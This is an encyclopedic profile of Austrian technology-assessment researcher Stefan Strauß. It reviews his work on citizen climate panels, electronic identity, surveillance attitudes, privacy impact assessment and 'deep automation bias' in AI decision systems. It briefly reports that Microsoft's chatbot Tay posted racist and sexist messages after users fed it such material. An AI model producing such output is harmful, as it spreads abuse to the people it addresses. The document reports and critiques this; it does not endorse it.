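# Stefan Strauß, technology assessment researcher at the Austrian Academy of Sciences

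## Education, institute and career

Stefan Strauß is an Austrian scholar of information systems, the discipline between computer science and management. He studies how digital technology affects the people who live and work with it. He has worked at the Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) of the Austrian Academy of Sciences in Vienna since 2008. He first studied electronic government and digital identity, then privacy and surveillance, then big data, and now works mainly on artificial intelligence (AI). ITA describes him as both a social and a computer scientist.

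### Technology assessment and ITA

Technology assessment (TA) is research on the social, legal and ethical consequences of a technology, done to inform policy and public debate. It began as a service to lawmakers. The Office of Technology Assessment gave the US Congress independent advice on scientific and technical questions from 1972 until a majority in Congress closed it in 1995. *Three Decades of Institutionalised TA in Austria* (Nentwich and Fuchs, 2021) describes how the idea spread to Austria. Ernest Braun, who later headed the first Austrian TA working group, argued in 1984 for an institute on the American model that would advise policymakers directly.

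The model did not transfer well. Austria's administration tended to be stronger than its parliament, and scientists and politicians were wary of each other. TA found its home in the Academy instead, as a working group from 1985 and as a full institute from 1994. (Nentwich and Fuchs both work at ITA, and Nentwich has directed it since 2006, so theirs is an inside account, though they base it on the Academy's archives and fourteen formal interviews.)

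ITA has no permanent departments. It puts together a new team for each project from a staff that includes sociologists, physicists, engineers, economists and political scientists. In *Portrait*, a description of the institute from the time of the Covid-19 pandemic, Riedlinger and Nentwich counted 26 employees, 20 of them academics, and about 15 projects running at once. The money comes from research funders such as the Austrian Science Fund and from clients that commission studies: government departments, the Chamber of Labour (the statutory body that represents Austrian employees), national and regional legislatures, and the European Union. ITA has examined 5G and health, the safety of nanomaterials, and an algorithm that the Austrian employment service planned to use for sorting job seekers. Clients choose many of the topics, so an ITA researcher's reports partly reflect what concerned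 Austrian institutions at the time.

The Austrian parliament has been one of these clients since 2017. ITA works for it together with the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT), a larger applied research organisation. Part of the work is monitoring. In *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung*, Nentwich, Weber and colleagues (2022) survey future topics for members of parliament, to alert them while there is still time to act. The two institutes also study single questions in depth, and the researchers present the results to parliament. Strauß has done so at least once, on power cuts.

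### From Linz to Vienna

Strauß grew up in Upper Austria and studied business informatics at Johannes Kepler University Linz, where he specialised in information engineering and management. He received his diploma in 2007 with a thesis on electronic government and what it might offer electronic democracy. Before he became a researcher, he worked in e-participation, the use of the internet to involve citizens in public decisions. He helped to plan and organise such processes in 2006 and 2007, after a stay in Berlin. He was also a web and software engineer on various development projects until 2008.

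He joined ITA in 2008 to work on electronic democracy and the politics of information technology. He received his doctorate in social and economic sciences from TU Wien in 2018, with a thesis on privacy and identification in which he proposed a framework for privacy impact assessment. Much of his published work predates the doctorate, including the six refereed papers that ITA lists for 2009 and 2010, all of which deal with how states manage electronic identity.

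His recent projects concern AI. CAIL, a study of AI in companies, ended with a final report in 2024. ITA's *Technology Competence for the Constructive Use of AI-Based Technology in Companies* lists the report under his name and that of his colleague Titus Udrea. AI.D, an education project, ran from January 2024 to June 2026, according to ITA's *Artificial Intelligence and the Shaping of Democracy*.

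In July 2025 the Austrian employment service published an interview with Strauß, *KI nimmt Arbeit nicht ab, sondern gestaltet diese um* ("AI does not take work away but reshapes it"), which is the most recent dated source to give him a title, Senior Academy Scientist. He was still at the institute on 20 October 2026, when ITA's news item *Projekt AI.D stärkt den Umgang mit KI* quoted him, without a title, as a member of the project team. Nentwich was still director that month, according to ITA's *Wie wir künftig mit künstlicher Intelligenz umgehen*.

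### e2democracy: citizens and local climate targets

One of Strauß's first large projects at ITA, e2democracy, took him back to citizen participation. To cut its emissions, a town depends on how its residents heat, eat, shop and travel, but the council can order very little of that. In *Citizen Participation in Local Climate Protection Policies*, Aichholzer and Strauß (2010) therefore treated participation as a necessary complement to regulation, because it can make people more willing and able to change their habits. The project aimed to test whether participation has this effect in practice, and whether it matters if people take part online or by traditional means.

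The researchers followed seven citizen panels, each of which worked with its local government:

- Bregenz and Mariazell in Austria
- Bremen, Bremerhaven and Wennigsen in Germany
- Pamplona and Saragossa in Spain

The organisers ran the seven processes in very similar ways so that the researchers could compare them. Every panel aimed to cut its emissions by 2% a year, measured in CO2 equivalent, which converts different greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

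Participants tracked their own consumption with an online carbon calculator or a household carbon log and drew up a new carbon balance every two months. This gave them regular feedback on their emissions and gave the researchers measurements over time. According to ITA, the team also used telephone and online surveys, expert interviews and an analysis of statistical data. The project was part of a European Science Foundation programme, and the Austrian Science Fund paid for the Austrian part. It won a prize for sustainability education from the German UNESCO Commission.

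*Using online carbon calculators for participation in local climate initiatives*, a 2012 paper listed among Strauß's publications, reports that participants learned about their own impact, became more aware of it and made more effort, which led to "slightly reduced CO2 emissions". Whether the panels reached the 2% target depended on the method of calculation. Some met it in full, others met it in part and one missed it entirely, but emissions generally fell even in the panels that did not fully meet it.

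The timing of the savings is perhaps the more useful result. The panels had saved about as much after one year of measuring as after two. People apparently did most of their learning in the first year, and the second mainly kept them from slipping back. This gives a council considering such a panel reason to expect a one-off gain early on rather than savings that keep growing.

Aichholzer (2014) also reported in *Local citizen engagement in climate protection* that the panels had trouble reaching wider segments of society. People willing to log their household's carbon every two months for two years probably care about the climate already, so a town could not assume that their neighbours would achieve the same savings. The balances are also based on self-reported data.

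Strauß co-wrote three chapters of *Evaluating e-Participation*, the 2016 book that presents the project. One covers forms of collaboration between citizens and government, another covers the evaluation approach and the field study, and the third compares the collaborations' results in different places. Other members of the project wrote the chapters that calculate the panels' carbon emissions.

### Cloud computing, infrastructure, electricity and social media

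Much of Strauß's other work at ITA consists of reports for clients, on subjects that range well beyond his own specialities. Between 2012 and 2014 he contributed to a study of cloud computing and social network sites for STOA, the European Parliament's technology assessment panel. The study checked the economic promises made for cloud computing and found that the market was growing more slowly than first forecast, which also meant fewer new jobs and a smaller contribution to growth. One of the interim reports advised treating the available figures with care, because writers defined cloud computing in different ways (some used the name for ordinary outsourcing) and because many of the numbers were expert estimates, made in the absence of reliable data over time. As is typical of technology assessment, the final study offered policymakers a list of options with reasons and left the choice to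 them. Its sixteen options included support for open and secure software, minimum requirements for contracts, and security certificates for cloud services.

The Academy's presidium commissioned the next study, *Digitaler Stillstand* ("Digital standstill"), on what happens when critical infrastructure fails in a networked society. Strauß and Jaro Krieger-Lamina wrote the 86-page report, which appeared in March 2017, and Walter Peissl led the project. Their main finding concerns dependencies between systems. A mobile phone network, for example, is only as reliable as its power supply. Failures can start with an outside event, an error built into a system or an unknown weak point, and can spread to services that people rely on daily. According to ITA's two-page dossier on the study for general readers, effective protection requires above all more awareness of these dependencies, which planners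 had previously underestimated.

The Austrian parliament next took up electricity, a dependency that most of the others share. ITA and AIT examined how secure the country's power supply is and how Austria should prepare for a blackout. Their 130-page final report of 2022 covers current developments, risks and possible protective measures. Strauß and Steffen Bettin presented it to parliament in an online session on 29 April that year. In June, a dossier by Strauß, Doris Allhutter and Michael Ornetzeder discussed the subject in the context of the energy transition.

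In 2023 Strauß returned to the theme of the 2017 study with another report of 130 pages, on digitalisation, vulnerability and the infrastructures society depends on. It covers the state of development, trends and the main challenges. That June he spoke on the same theme at a Vienna conference on the infrastructures of the future. In the title of his talk, he asked whether the hype about digital infrastructure was giving way to a critical degree of "hyper-connectivity".

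Strauß wrote his 2007 diploma thesis on the prospects that the internet opened for democracy. In 2024 he returned to the subject of democracy with the Academy's statement on whether social media endanger it. An ad hoc working group of the Academy wrote the 47-page text, which ITA lists among Strauß's research reports. On 26 February 2024 he gave one of the keynotes at a forum in parliament on social media as a danger to democracy. He spoke about distorted debate and new partial publics, the separate audiences into which a common public sphere can divide. In May, according to ITA, he joined a parliamentary round table on TikTok and the radicalisation of children and young people.

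### Collaborators

ITA forms its teams project by project, so Strauß has worked with the same colleagues on unrelated subjects. Allhutter worked with him on household emissions and, years later, on the power supply. Peissl has worked with him on subjects ranging from surveillance to biometrics, the identification of people by bodily features such as the face or fingerprints. Strauß and the director, Nentwich, wrote about privacy in social networks for the book of a 2013 conference in Prague, which came out of PACITA, a European project to spread TA among parliaments.

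| Colleague | Work with Strauß |
| --- | --- |
| Georg Aichholzer | e2democracy: the 2010 article and three book chapters (2016) |
| Doris Allhutter | Two of the e2democracy chapters (2016); dossier on power supply (2022) |
| Walter Peissl | Head of the infrastructure project (2017); dossiers on surveillance (2015), infrastructure (2018) and biometrics (2021) |
| Jaro Krieger-Lamina | Infrastructure report (2017) and dossier (2018); dossier on surveillance (2015) |
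| Johann Čas | Dossier on surveillance (2015); co-editor of the 2017 book with Strauß's chapter on privacy and security |
| Michael Nentwich | Conference paper and dossier on privacy in social networks (2013) |
| Michael Ornetzeder | Report on smart energy for small and medium consumers (2016); dossier on power supply (2022) |
| Alexander Bogner | Talk on political inclusion in the age of Twitter (2019) |
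| Felix Schaber | Dossier on biometrics (2021) |
| Steffen Bettin | Presentation of the blackout study to parliament (2022) |
| Titus Udrea | CAIL, including its final report (2024) |

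## Case studies and citizen consultations on identity, privacy and surveillance

Strauß's early research at ITA dealt with electronic identity (eID), a digital means, usually issued or recognised by a state, of proving who one is to an online service. In 2008 and 2009 he worked on the Austrian part of a project that compared several national systems. The Austrian study drew on official documents, technical specifications, practical tests in the role of a user, and 20 interviews with the main people involved in e-government.

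### How the Austrian citizen card worked

If a state gives every resident one number and uses it everywhere, any two offices can match their records on the same person. The designers of the Austrian system tried to prevent this. Strauß (2011), in *The Limits of Control*, describes how:

1. Every resident has a unique number in the Central Register of Residents.
2. The card holds only an encrypted version of that number, the sourcePIN.
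3. When someone uses a public service, the system derives a further number from the sourcePIN, valid only for the sector of government that provides the service. There are 26 sectors, such as tax, health and education.
4. Only that sector, or another with permission to use the number, may store it.

The derivation is one-way, so nobody can recover the sourcePIN from a sector's number. The tax office and the health authorities identify the same person by different numbers, and neither can work out the other's. Austria also did not tie the eID to a single card. ITA lists a 2010 article by Strauß on the country's "multi-card concept" and the relationship between the citizen ID and social security cards.

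This was better than what most of Europe had. Belgium, for example, stored the unique identifier directly on the card. But Strauß still saw serious gaps. One of the 26 sectors is delivery, the sending out of verdicts and official documents, and delivery is part of almost every public service. Critics therefore suspected that authorities could use the delivery number to link a person's records across sectors, which is just what the designers wanted to rule out. Almost every service also still processed names, addresses and dates of birth, and with those an office can match records without any special number. Card holders had no influence over which number or which data a service used. (Belgium did better on one point: its citizens could see which agencies had opened their records.)

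Interviews and specifications can establish that such linking was possible. They can't establish whether any Austrian authority did it.

### The control dilemma

Strauß drew a more general argument from cases like this one. Governments and companies introduce identity management partly because people have lost control over their personal data online. But once a convenient eID exists, more services will ask for it, and people can do fewer things anonymously. The attempt to restore control could then reduce it further, a problem he calls the control dilemma.

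Part of the problem is what Strauß calls the identity shadow, the data that accompany the use of an eID and can identify a person without it. Some describe the person, such as a postcode or date of birth, and others come from the device, such as an IP address or the browser history. None of them has to be unique, because a combination may fit only one person. Even security measures add to the shadow. A system that logs every use of an eID to detect misuse also produces a fairly complete record of what the holder does online.

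The other part is function creep, the use of identification data for purposes nobody originally intended. Strauß cites eID cards that people in various countries already used for public libraries, public transport, chat rooms and online games. An eID becomes compulsory in practice once enough services require it, even if no law does.

He proposed that people should be able to create and manage their own pseudonyms. He also discussed expiry dates for data, and mentioned Vanish, a system for self-destructing data, and the weaknesses other researchers had found in it. He concluded that an expiry date was more useful as a policy principle than as a technical fix. His most concrete idea was to let privacy organisations take random samples from government databases to check that records are unlinkable, since individual users cannot check this themselves.

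The dilemma is a prediction, because Strauß shows that function creep happens but doesn't measure whether people with an eID end up with less control than people without one. People without an eID also leave their names and addresses online.

### Social networks

Social networks raise the same problem outside government. Strauß's reports for the European Parliament's study of cloud computing and social network sites include a 52-page annex on the networks. It covers their history, their users' motives and their potential for political participation, and examines their effects on privacy in more depth. The study's team saw no contradiction between protecting privacy and making the European technology industry more competitive. They suggested that Europe turn privacy into a "location advantage", for example by creating a European Data Protection Board and applying European law to companies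 based elsewhere. Both ideas became part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, though the reform was already under way when the study appeared.

In a 2013 article, Strauß and Nentwich argued that social networks blur the boundary between public and private spaces. A network's social graph, its map of who is connected to whom, exposes relationships that used to be hard for outsiders to see. Its plugins, such as a login button on another company's website, link people's activity inside the network to their activity elsewhere. Providers also change their features quickly, often without consent. Strauß and Nentwich expected every type of privacy to suffer as the networks added biometrics and moved to mobile phones. They called for public policy to promote privacy by design, in which developers build protection into a system from the start, and for more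 effort to make users aware of the risks.

### SurPRISE: asking citizens about surveillance

These studies draw on documents, experts and technical analysis. In SurPRISE, an EU project that ITA coordinated for three years from February 2012, researchers asked citizens about surveillance. Security policy is often based on the assumption that people must give up some privacy to be safer, and that they accept this. The researchers wanted to know whether citizens think this way, and what makes a surveillance technology acceptable to them.

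The project held 12 citizen summits in Austria, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Norway, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in the first half of 2014. About 1,800 people took part, and 1,772 gave valid responses. According to Sally Dibb of Coventry University, each country considered two of three technologies:

- smart CCTV, cameras with software that can recognise such things as faces or patterns of behaviour
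- deep packet inspection (DPI), which examines the content of internet traffic on its way through the network
- smartphone location tracking

SurPRISE's *Final publishable summary report* describes the procedure. Participants received a booklet of about 40 pages in advance. On the day they watched a seven-minute film on each technology, in which experts with different interests discussed its advantages and drawbacks. They answered about a hundred questions with handheld voting devices and saw the results of each vote immediately. Between votes they talked in groups of six to eight, and at the end each group wrote recommendations to policymakers.

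Strauß (2017), in *A game of hide-and-seek?*, presents the main figures. 64% of participants agreed that surveillance technologies improve public security. At the same time, 70% thought that someone would probably abuse the technologies, 70% worried that others collect too much information about them, and 91% worried that others might share it without their permission. 69% feared that someone might use it against them. (Strauß's text has "near to 80 per cent" here, but the answers in his chart add up to 69.)

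Opinions differed a lot by technology:

| Share of participants who agreed | Smart CCTV | DPI | Location tracking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is an effective national security tool | 64% | 43% | 55% |
| I feel more secure when it is in operation | 43% | 12% | 27% |
| The idea of it makes me uncomfortable | 39% | 66% | 45% |
| I worry about how its use could develop | 67% | 84% | 65% |

People were most uncomfortable with deep packet inspection (DPI) and also thought it the least effective technology. This goes against the idea that a technology has to be intrusive to work, at least as citizens see it. But the figures don't show which opinion came first, and people who dislike DPI may rate it badly on everything.

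The researchers also tested statistically which factors were associated with acceptance. These included trust in security agencies and whether a technology targets specific suspects or monitors everyone. Older people were more accepting. Education and income made no significant difference, and neither did a stronger sense of threat, except where people worried about their safety online.

The summits are good evidence of what people think once they have read about a subject and discussed it with others, and the discussions give some of their reasons. They are much weaker evidence of what the general public thinks. The organisers looked for a mix of ages, occupations and regions, and excluded people with expertise in the subject, but those who came were willing to spend a whole day on it. Five countries hired contractors to recruit participants, while the other four used postal invitations,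 advertisements and similar channels. The summits took place less than a year after Edward Snowden's first disclosures about mass surveillance, which may have raised concern. The comparison between the three technologies is weaker still, because participants in each country judged only two of them. The columns in the table therefore come from different mixes of countries, and opinions varied widely between countries. In Spain, 91% of participants worried that surveillance technologies are eroding privacy in general, compared with 38% in Hungary.

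Strauß wrote the Austrian country report, *Citizen Summits on Privacy, Security and Surveillance* (2014), and the Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) also lists the 2015 synthesis report on all the summits among his publications. The project's recommendations include limits on untargeted mass surveillance, stronger data protection authorities, and economic and social policies against the causes of insecurity. The last of these reflects citizens' wish for alternatives that don't depend on technology. ITA's *Surveillance and Privacy* (2014), which covers SurPRISE and two related projects, also puts this wish first. The project also recommended making technology assessment part of the development of security technologies from the start, perhaps because a technology assessment institute led the project.

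The project has ended, but in *Developing the Citizen Summit Method*, Dibb, Ball and Degli-Esposti (2025) see great potential for its method in internet governance, where policy choices are complex and carry high risks for citizens.

### Must people pay for security with privacy?

Strauß used the SurPRISE data to argue against the trade-off model, the claim that more security requires less privacy. He thinks the model makes politicians overlook measures that don't intrude on anyone, because people who assume that security means gathering personal information stop looking for alternatives. A stronger cockpit door, for instance, protects passengers without collecting any data about them.

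His legal objection is, I think it fair to say of any reading of the chapter, the strongest part of the argument.

European human rights law allows the state to interfere with privacy only as an exception, when the interference is lawful and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The trade-off model instead treats interference as a normal part of every security measure. Strauß adds that privacy and security both serve liberty, so a policy that gives up one for the other undermines its own purpose. Following the American legal scholar Daniel Solove, he wants governments to ask how to protect privacy rather than whether to protect it.

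He also challenges the saying that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. Of the participants, 34% agreed with a version of it and 50% disagreed. But even among those who agreed, 52% worried that others collect too much information about them, and 83% worried that others might share it without permission. For Strauß, this shows that privacy is about more than secrets, because people who have done nothing wrong still care who uses their information and for what.

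A defender of the trade-off model could reasonably point out that participants did accept some intrusion, provided that there was concrete suspicion and a judge had approved it. The SurPRISE team also accepts a kind of trade-off, since its criteria for an acceptable technology include that the benefits "largely outweigh" the costs. For DPI, the statistical analysis fitted the trade-off model: people who thought it both intrusive and effective were more willing to accept it. The results therefore count against the strong claim that security always requires giving up privacy and that citizens agree to this, but not against weighing the two when a particular measure brings them into conflict. Strauß himself accepts such weighing when he appeals to proportionality.

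Strauß also studied the costs of surveillance in connection with IRISS, an EU project on surveillance and the resilience of societies. His contribution to the book *Surveillance in Europe* (2015) works towards a taxonomy of these social and economic costs.

### A typology of identifiable information

Even if privacy and security don't have to conflict, someone still has to check how a given system that handles personal information affects privacy. A privacy impact assessment (PIA) is a structured way to do this, ideally before anyone uses the system. The GDPR requires one in certain cases, such as large-scale monitoring of public places, but doesn't specify how to carry it out.

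Strauß's doctoral thesis, *Chasing shadows* (2017), proposes a framework for this. He starts from a weakness in existing approaches, one of which distinguishes seven types of privacy, such as privacy of communication, of location, and of thoughts and feelings. By his count, smartphones and social media each affect all seven at least partly, so the list doesn't help anyone decide what to fix.

He therefore begins with identifiability, the degree to which information can lead to a particular person, directly or in combination with other sources. Without it, he argues, information can't affect anyone's privacy. An observer doesn't need a name, only some way of telling one person from others. Strauß separates personally identifiable information (PII), which describes the person, from technically identifiable information (TII), which arises when the person uses a technology. He divides both into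 four dimensions. For a social media account, his examples include:

| Dimension | Personal (PII) | Technical (TII) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Substantial: who someone is | Name, gender, photo | Username, e-mail address, IP address |
| Spatio-temporal: where and when | Date of birth, home address, current location | Date and time of logins |
| Relational: connections | Friends, family, employment status | Social graph, other websites visited with the account's login |
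| Interactional: what someone does | Interests, hobbies, education | Posts, "likes", search terms, videos watched |

The right-hand column is the main addition. Existing PIA guides are inconsistent about such data. Some classify IP addresses as personal data, while others don't cover them at all.

An assessment team first asks whether the system processes any information that relates to a person. Unless the answer is a clear no, the team lists everyone who handles the information, inside and outside the organisation, and all connected databases and services. It then records each item of PII and TII with its source, storage period, purpose and any access by third parties. From this list the team identifies risks, compares them with existing safeguards and adds new safeguards where necessary. The process ends with a report.

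Strauß illustrates the list with a fictional online shop that takes a customer's photo from a social media profile, keeps it indefinitely and shares it with third parties. The customer may have accepted the social network's terms without knowing that a shop would use the picture. The shop also collects the customer's location for no defined purpose, so it could stop collecting it, and holds a social security number it probably doesn't need. A team can see these problems without a sophisticated theory once it has written the items down.

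The four dimensions are less convincing than the division into PII and TII. In Strauß's example of an e-mail application, the content of a message appears under both headings. He acknowledges that the categories overlap and says that in many cases a team can manage with PII and TII alone. He also left detailed empirical testing to future work, so the thesis doesn't show that teams using the typology find more risks than teams using an ordinary guide.

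His book *Privacy and Identity in a Networked Society: Refining Privacy Impact Assessment* followed in 2019. In the Institute of Technology Assessment's *Privacy and Identity in Digital Transformation* (2019), he argued that privacy was "not only possible, but more necessary than ever", though data protection needed a different kind of governance.

### The body as an identifier

Biometric features belong to the substantial dimension of the typology and are unusually durable. Strauß treats durability as a risk in itself because the longer identifying information remains available, the more chances there are to link it with something else.

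He took up the subject in 2021 with a 96-page report for ITA on biometric methods for consumers. In a chapter for a consumer policy yearbook the same year, he asked whether biometrics was a convenient key technology or a surveillance tool. A 2023 article, *The body as permanent digital identity?*, deals with the social and ethical implications of biometrics as a mainstream technology.

Unlike the citizen card, biometric traits are permanent. People can replace a stolen card or a copied password, but not a fingerprint. SurPRISE also held smaller citizen meetings in five countries. Participants generally thought biometric identification reliable, safe and not intrusive, but they worried about the databases. They had a point, since people can't cancel a fingerprint once someone has copied it from a database.

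## Conceptual papers on big data, deep learning and automation bias

Strauß's privacy research deals mainly with who can get information about people. From 2015 he also wrote a series of conceptual papers about what people conclude from large amounts of data. The papers are based on definitions, published cases and other people's research. Apart from a few conversations with chatbots, he collected no data for them. They lead to the concept of deep automation bias (DAB), his term for uncritical trust in computer output that AI has made hard to check.

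### Trust in correlations

Datafication turns everyday activities into machine-readable data, which gives analysts huge collections to search for patterns. In *Datafication and the Seductive Power of Uncertainty*, Strauß (2015) gives counterexamples to some enthusiasts' claims that a large enough collection makes up for poor data and that a correlation is enough to act on. For example, US spending on science, space and technology correlates almost perfectly with suicides by hanging, strangulation and suffocation.

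Nobody would act on that example. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from people's web searches, was more convincing, yet it overestimated flu by more than 50% in two seasons. The genetic testing company 23andMe told a customer that he had two mutations typical of a severe muscle disease. He checked his own data, which few customers could have done, and found that the mutations were in different genes. The software had failed to take this into account.

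Strauß also argues that a prediction becomes hard to check once somebody acts on it. A doctor gave a lupus patient blood thinners because an analysis of patient data suggested a risk of clots. No clot formed, so either the drug worked or the patient was never at risk. His argument holds for a single patient, but researchers can settle the question for a group by treating some patients and not others.

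More broadly, he worries about what he calls "normalized uncertainty". As analysis becomes more complex and automated, correcting an error can be harder than living with it, so organisations learn to accept results they can't verify.

A 2018 chapter in *The politics and policies of big data* applies this to securitisation, a way of governing that treats security as a permanent task tied to political aims. Much of the chapter's outline follows the 2015 paper. Strauß thinks big data's promise to predict events suits securitisation policies well, though he doesn't regard big data as a surveillance technology in general. The problem of the lupus patient is worse here, because the police can't easily show that a crime they prevented would have happened.

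### From supporting decisions to automating them

In *From Big Data to Deep Learning*, Strauß (2018) distinguishes big data, which is meant to improve human decisions, from AI, which is meant to automate them. He writes about deep learning in particular, in which a network of many layers learns from the data which features matter.

He contrasts this with rule-based software. A rule-based system may baffle its users, but it behaves predictably, and an expert can trace a fault to a rule. A self-learning system depends on what it has learned from data and may change as it learns more, so even its developers may be unable to explain a result. DAB therefore combines people's tendency to trust computers with technology that is getting harder to check. The two reinforce each other, because someone who can't check a result is tempted to assume it is right.

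Strauß divides DAB into three sub-problems:

- **Poor learning quality.** Microsoft's chatbot Tay began to post racist and sexist messages after users fed it such material. Better data would help, but he argues that any computable version of social life leaves something out.
- **Lacking accountability.** If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, nobody can properly answer for it. The system also computes faster than a person can follow.
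- **Conflict between human and machine autonomy.** Strauß takes autonomy in Kant's sense, as self-rule guided by principles that one could want everyone to follow. Machines can't do this, so people stay responsible for what machines do while having less influence over it.

The possible result is "intelligentia obscura", AI that affects people in ways that nobody can verify or control. People become more transparent to machines that are increasingly hard to understand.

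Some of the 2018 paper is out of date. Strauß described deep learning as powerful statistics, not far from automated trial and error, which worked for chess or image recognition but not necessarily in real situations. He pointed to fatal crashes of self-driving cars and to the chatbots of the time, one of which told him that it was an eight-year-old boy and later a middle-aged woman called Tatyana. AI has since become far more capable, but DAB doesn't depend on AI performing badly. If anything, people have less reason to check a system that is usually right, and are more likely to miss its errors.

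### The facial recognition figure

One number in the paper needs correcting. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, the police's facial recognition system produced 2,470 possible matches with custody pictures, of which 2,297 were wrong. Strauß calls this an "error rate of 92 per cent", a percentage also given in the BBC's *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League*. It rounds to 93%, and it is the share of matches that were false, not the share of scanned people who were wrongly flagged. If the cameras scanned only a third of the about 170,000 people in the city for the match, the system wrongly flagged about 4% of those it scanned.

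Both ways of counting are useful. A passer-by wants to know the chance of a false match, which was fairly low. An officer looking at an alert wants to know whether to believe it, and about 13 out of 14 alerts were false. Officers who trusted the alerts blindly could have stopped some 2,000 innocent people. But according to the BBC, the chief constable said that officers act only on confirmed identifications and had wrongly arrested no one. So the case is evidence of a poor system and doesn't show automation bias.

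Later systems have done much better. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) cites London police figures of 10 false alerts and 962 arrests in a year. Eight of the 10 people falsely flagged were black, though the force considers the sample too small to show a bias. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* gives a false alert rate of 0.0003%, but that is a share of the more than three million faces scanned, so it isn't comparable with Cardiff's 93%.

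Greater accuracy doesn't address Strauß's main objection, which was about privacy and democracy. The London cameras still scanned three million faces to find perhaps a few thousand people. A court has since found this lawful, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

### Why removing bias is not enough

By 2021, many researchers were working on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, and much of their work was on technical ways to remove bias from data and models. In *Deep Automation Bias* (2021), Strauß considers this work necessary but insufficient.

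Bias can appear after a system leaves the laboratory. A program that allocates resources well in a large hospital may mislead a small rural clinic, even if nobody has changed it. Cleaning the training data won't prevent that. Automatic debiasing can also make matters worse, because it can hide both the bias and the correction from users. And there is no agreed definition of fairness for a program to apply. An organisation may use a technical fix to avoid responsibility, by treating an ethical problem as a software fault that it has dealt with.

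Strauß therefore calls the problem wicked, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber's term for social planning problems that have no definitive formulation, no final test of a solution and no point at which they are finished. He expects engineers to object that software does have a definitive formulation and clear rules, and replies that an AI system stops being a closed system once it interacts with people. This is convincing as an argument that there is no final test, since no measurement will settle for good that a hiring system is fair. It is less convincing for Rittel and Webber's claim that planners have only one shot and no room for trial and error, because developers test and repair software all the time.

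### Factors on both sides

Strauß uses an autopilot to explain how deep automation bias arises. A conventional autopilot follows rules, and its model of the surroundings is plausible enough for pilots to notice when something is wrong and take over. Some automation bias remains, but training and good design reduce it. He then imagines an autopilot based on deep learning that keeps optimising the route and leaves pilots no effective way to intervene. They would always lag behind its decisions, and their corrections would conflict with its next actions. An explanation of its actions would be useless to them if they couldn't act on it.

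His model has the same two sides, system behaviour and user practice. The system side includes the quality of the system's data and learning, its usability, its complexity and opacity, and whether people can scrutinise it. The user side includes skills, practical experience, time, knowledge, awareness of the problem and the ability to intervene. Each factor has a counterpart on the other side. Usability, for instance, is paired with user skills, because a clumsy system takes more skill to use.

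Uncertainty links the two sides. An opaque system leaves users unsure what it is doing, and inexperienced or hurried users are less able to find out. Users may then rely on the system too much, which is ordinary automation bias, and may lose control over it. The risk grows as the system's behaviour departs further from what users expect. Strauß calls DAB a "metarisk" because it can lead to other risks, such as undetected discrimination.

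His account of machine learning is weaker. He ranks supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, as less automated than deep learning. But supervised learning is a training method, and deep learning uses a type of model that is often trained that way. How much a system automates also depends on how people use its output. A simple formula that rejects job applicants without human review automates more than a deep network that makes suggestions to a recruiter. Strauß also tends to equate opaque systems with ones that keep changing, but developers usually stop training a model before they release it, so it can be opaque without changing from day to day.

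### Hiring software and the four review levels

The 2021 paper ends with a draft procedure for detecting deep automation bias. One person, or ideally several, who understand both the system and its setting regularly examine the system's input, output and actions at four levels. They need not be developers. They move to the next level only if no significant doubt remains. Otherwise, experts with technical, organisational, legal and ethical skills carry out an in-depth review. Strauß also recommends such a review from time to time when nothing seems wrong.

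His hiring example is a good test of the levels, although he doesn't apply them to it himself. Journalists found that software for assessing job applicants included their video background in the score, so an applicant in front of a bookshelf seemed better qualified. Deep automation bias occurs when a recruiter accepts this score without question.

| Level | What reviewers ask | Applied to the hiring software |
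| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicability | Can we understand how the system behaves? | Recruiters see a score but not what produced it, which is reason enough for an in-depth review. |
| Validity | Does it work correctly, with accurate information? | It may pass: the bookshelf is real, and the software calculates the score as designed. |
| Plausibility | Does the result make sense, and can we trace and reproduce it? | It fails if someone submits the same interview with and without the bookshelf and the score changes. |
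| Acceptability | Does it suit the context, legally and ethically? | It fails: furniture has nothing to do with qualifications. The employer should stop using the software until the review is finished. |

Applied strictly, the procedure would stop the software at the first level. But if the vendor's explanation satisfies the employer, the fault will be found only when somebody thinks of varying the background, which the model does not require. A reviewer who looks at applicants one at a time will see a series of reasonable scores. Reviewers can also have automation bias, and those who trust the software will probably find its scores plausible.

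Strauß notes that a developer could make the software ignore backgrounds and still leave it using other irrelevant criteria. He is right, but the test that shows the software responds to a bookshelf in the background is itself technical. The procedure needs such tests more than his criticism of technical fixes suggests.

### Evidence on reliance and opacity

Experiments support the older half of the argument, that people follow wrong advice from computers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, and those whose advice was error-free scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Because the study compared bad advice with good advice,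 part of this difference may come from good advice helping the second group.

All these physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. This is awkward for Strauß, who relies heavily on awareness and training. The trial shows that 20 hours of training were not enough, but it doesn't show that training is useless, because there was no untrained group for comparison.

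The effect also depends on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four negative studies gave experts tasks from their own field. Five of the positive studies gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Strauß's list of factors fits these findings well, but he doesn't weight them, so his model can't predict which will matter most in a given workplace.

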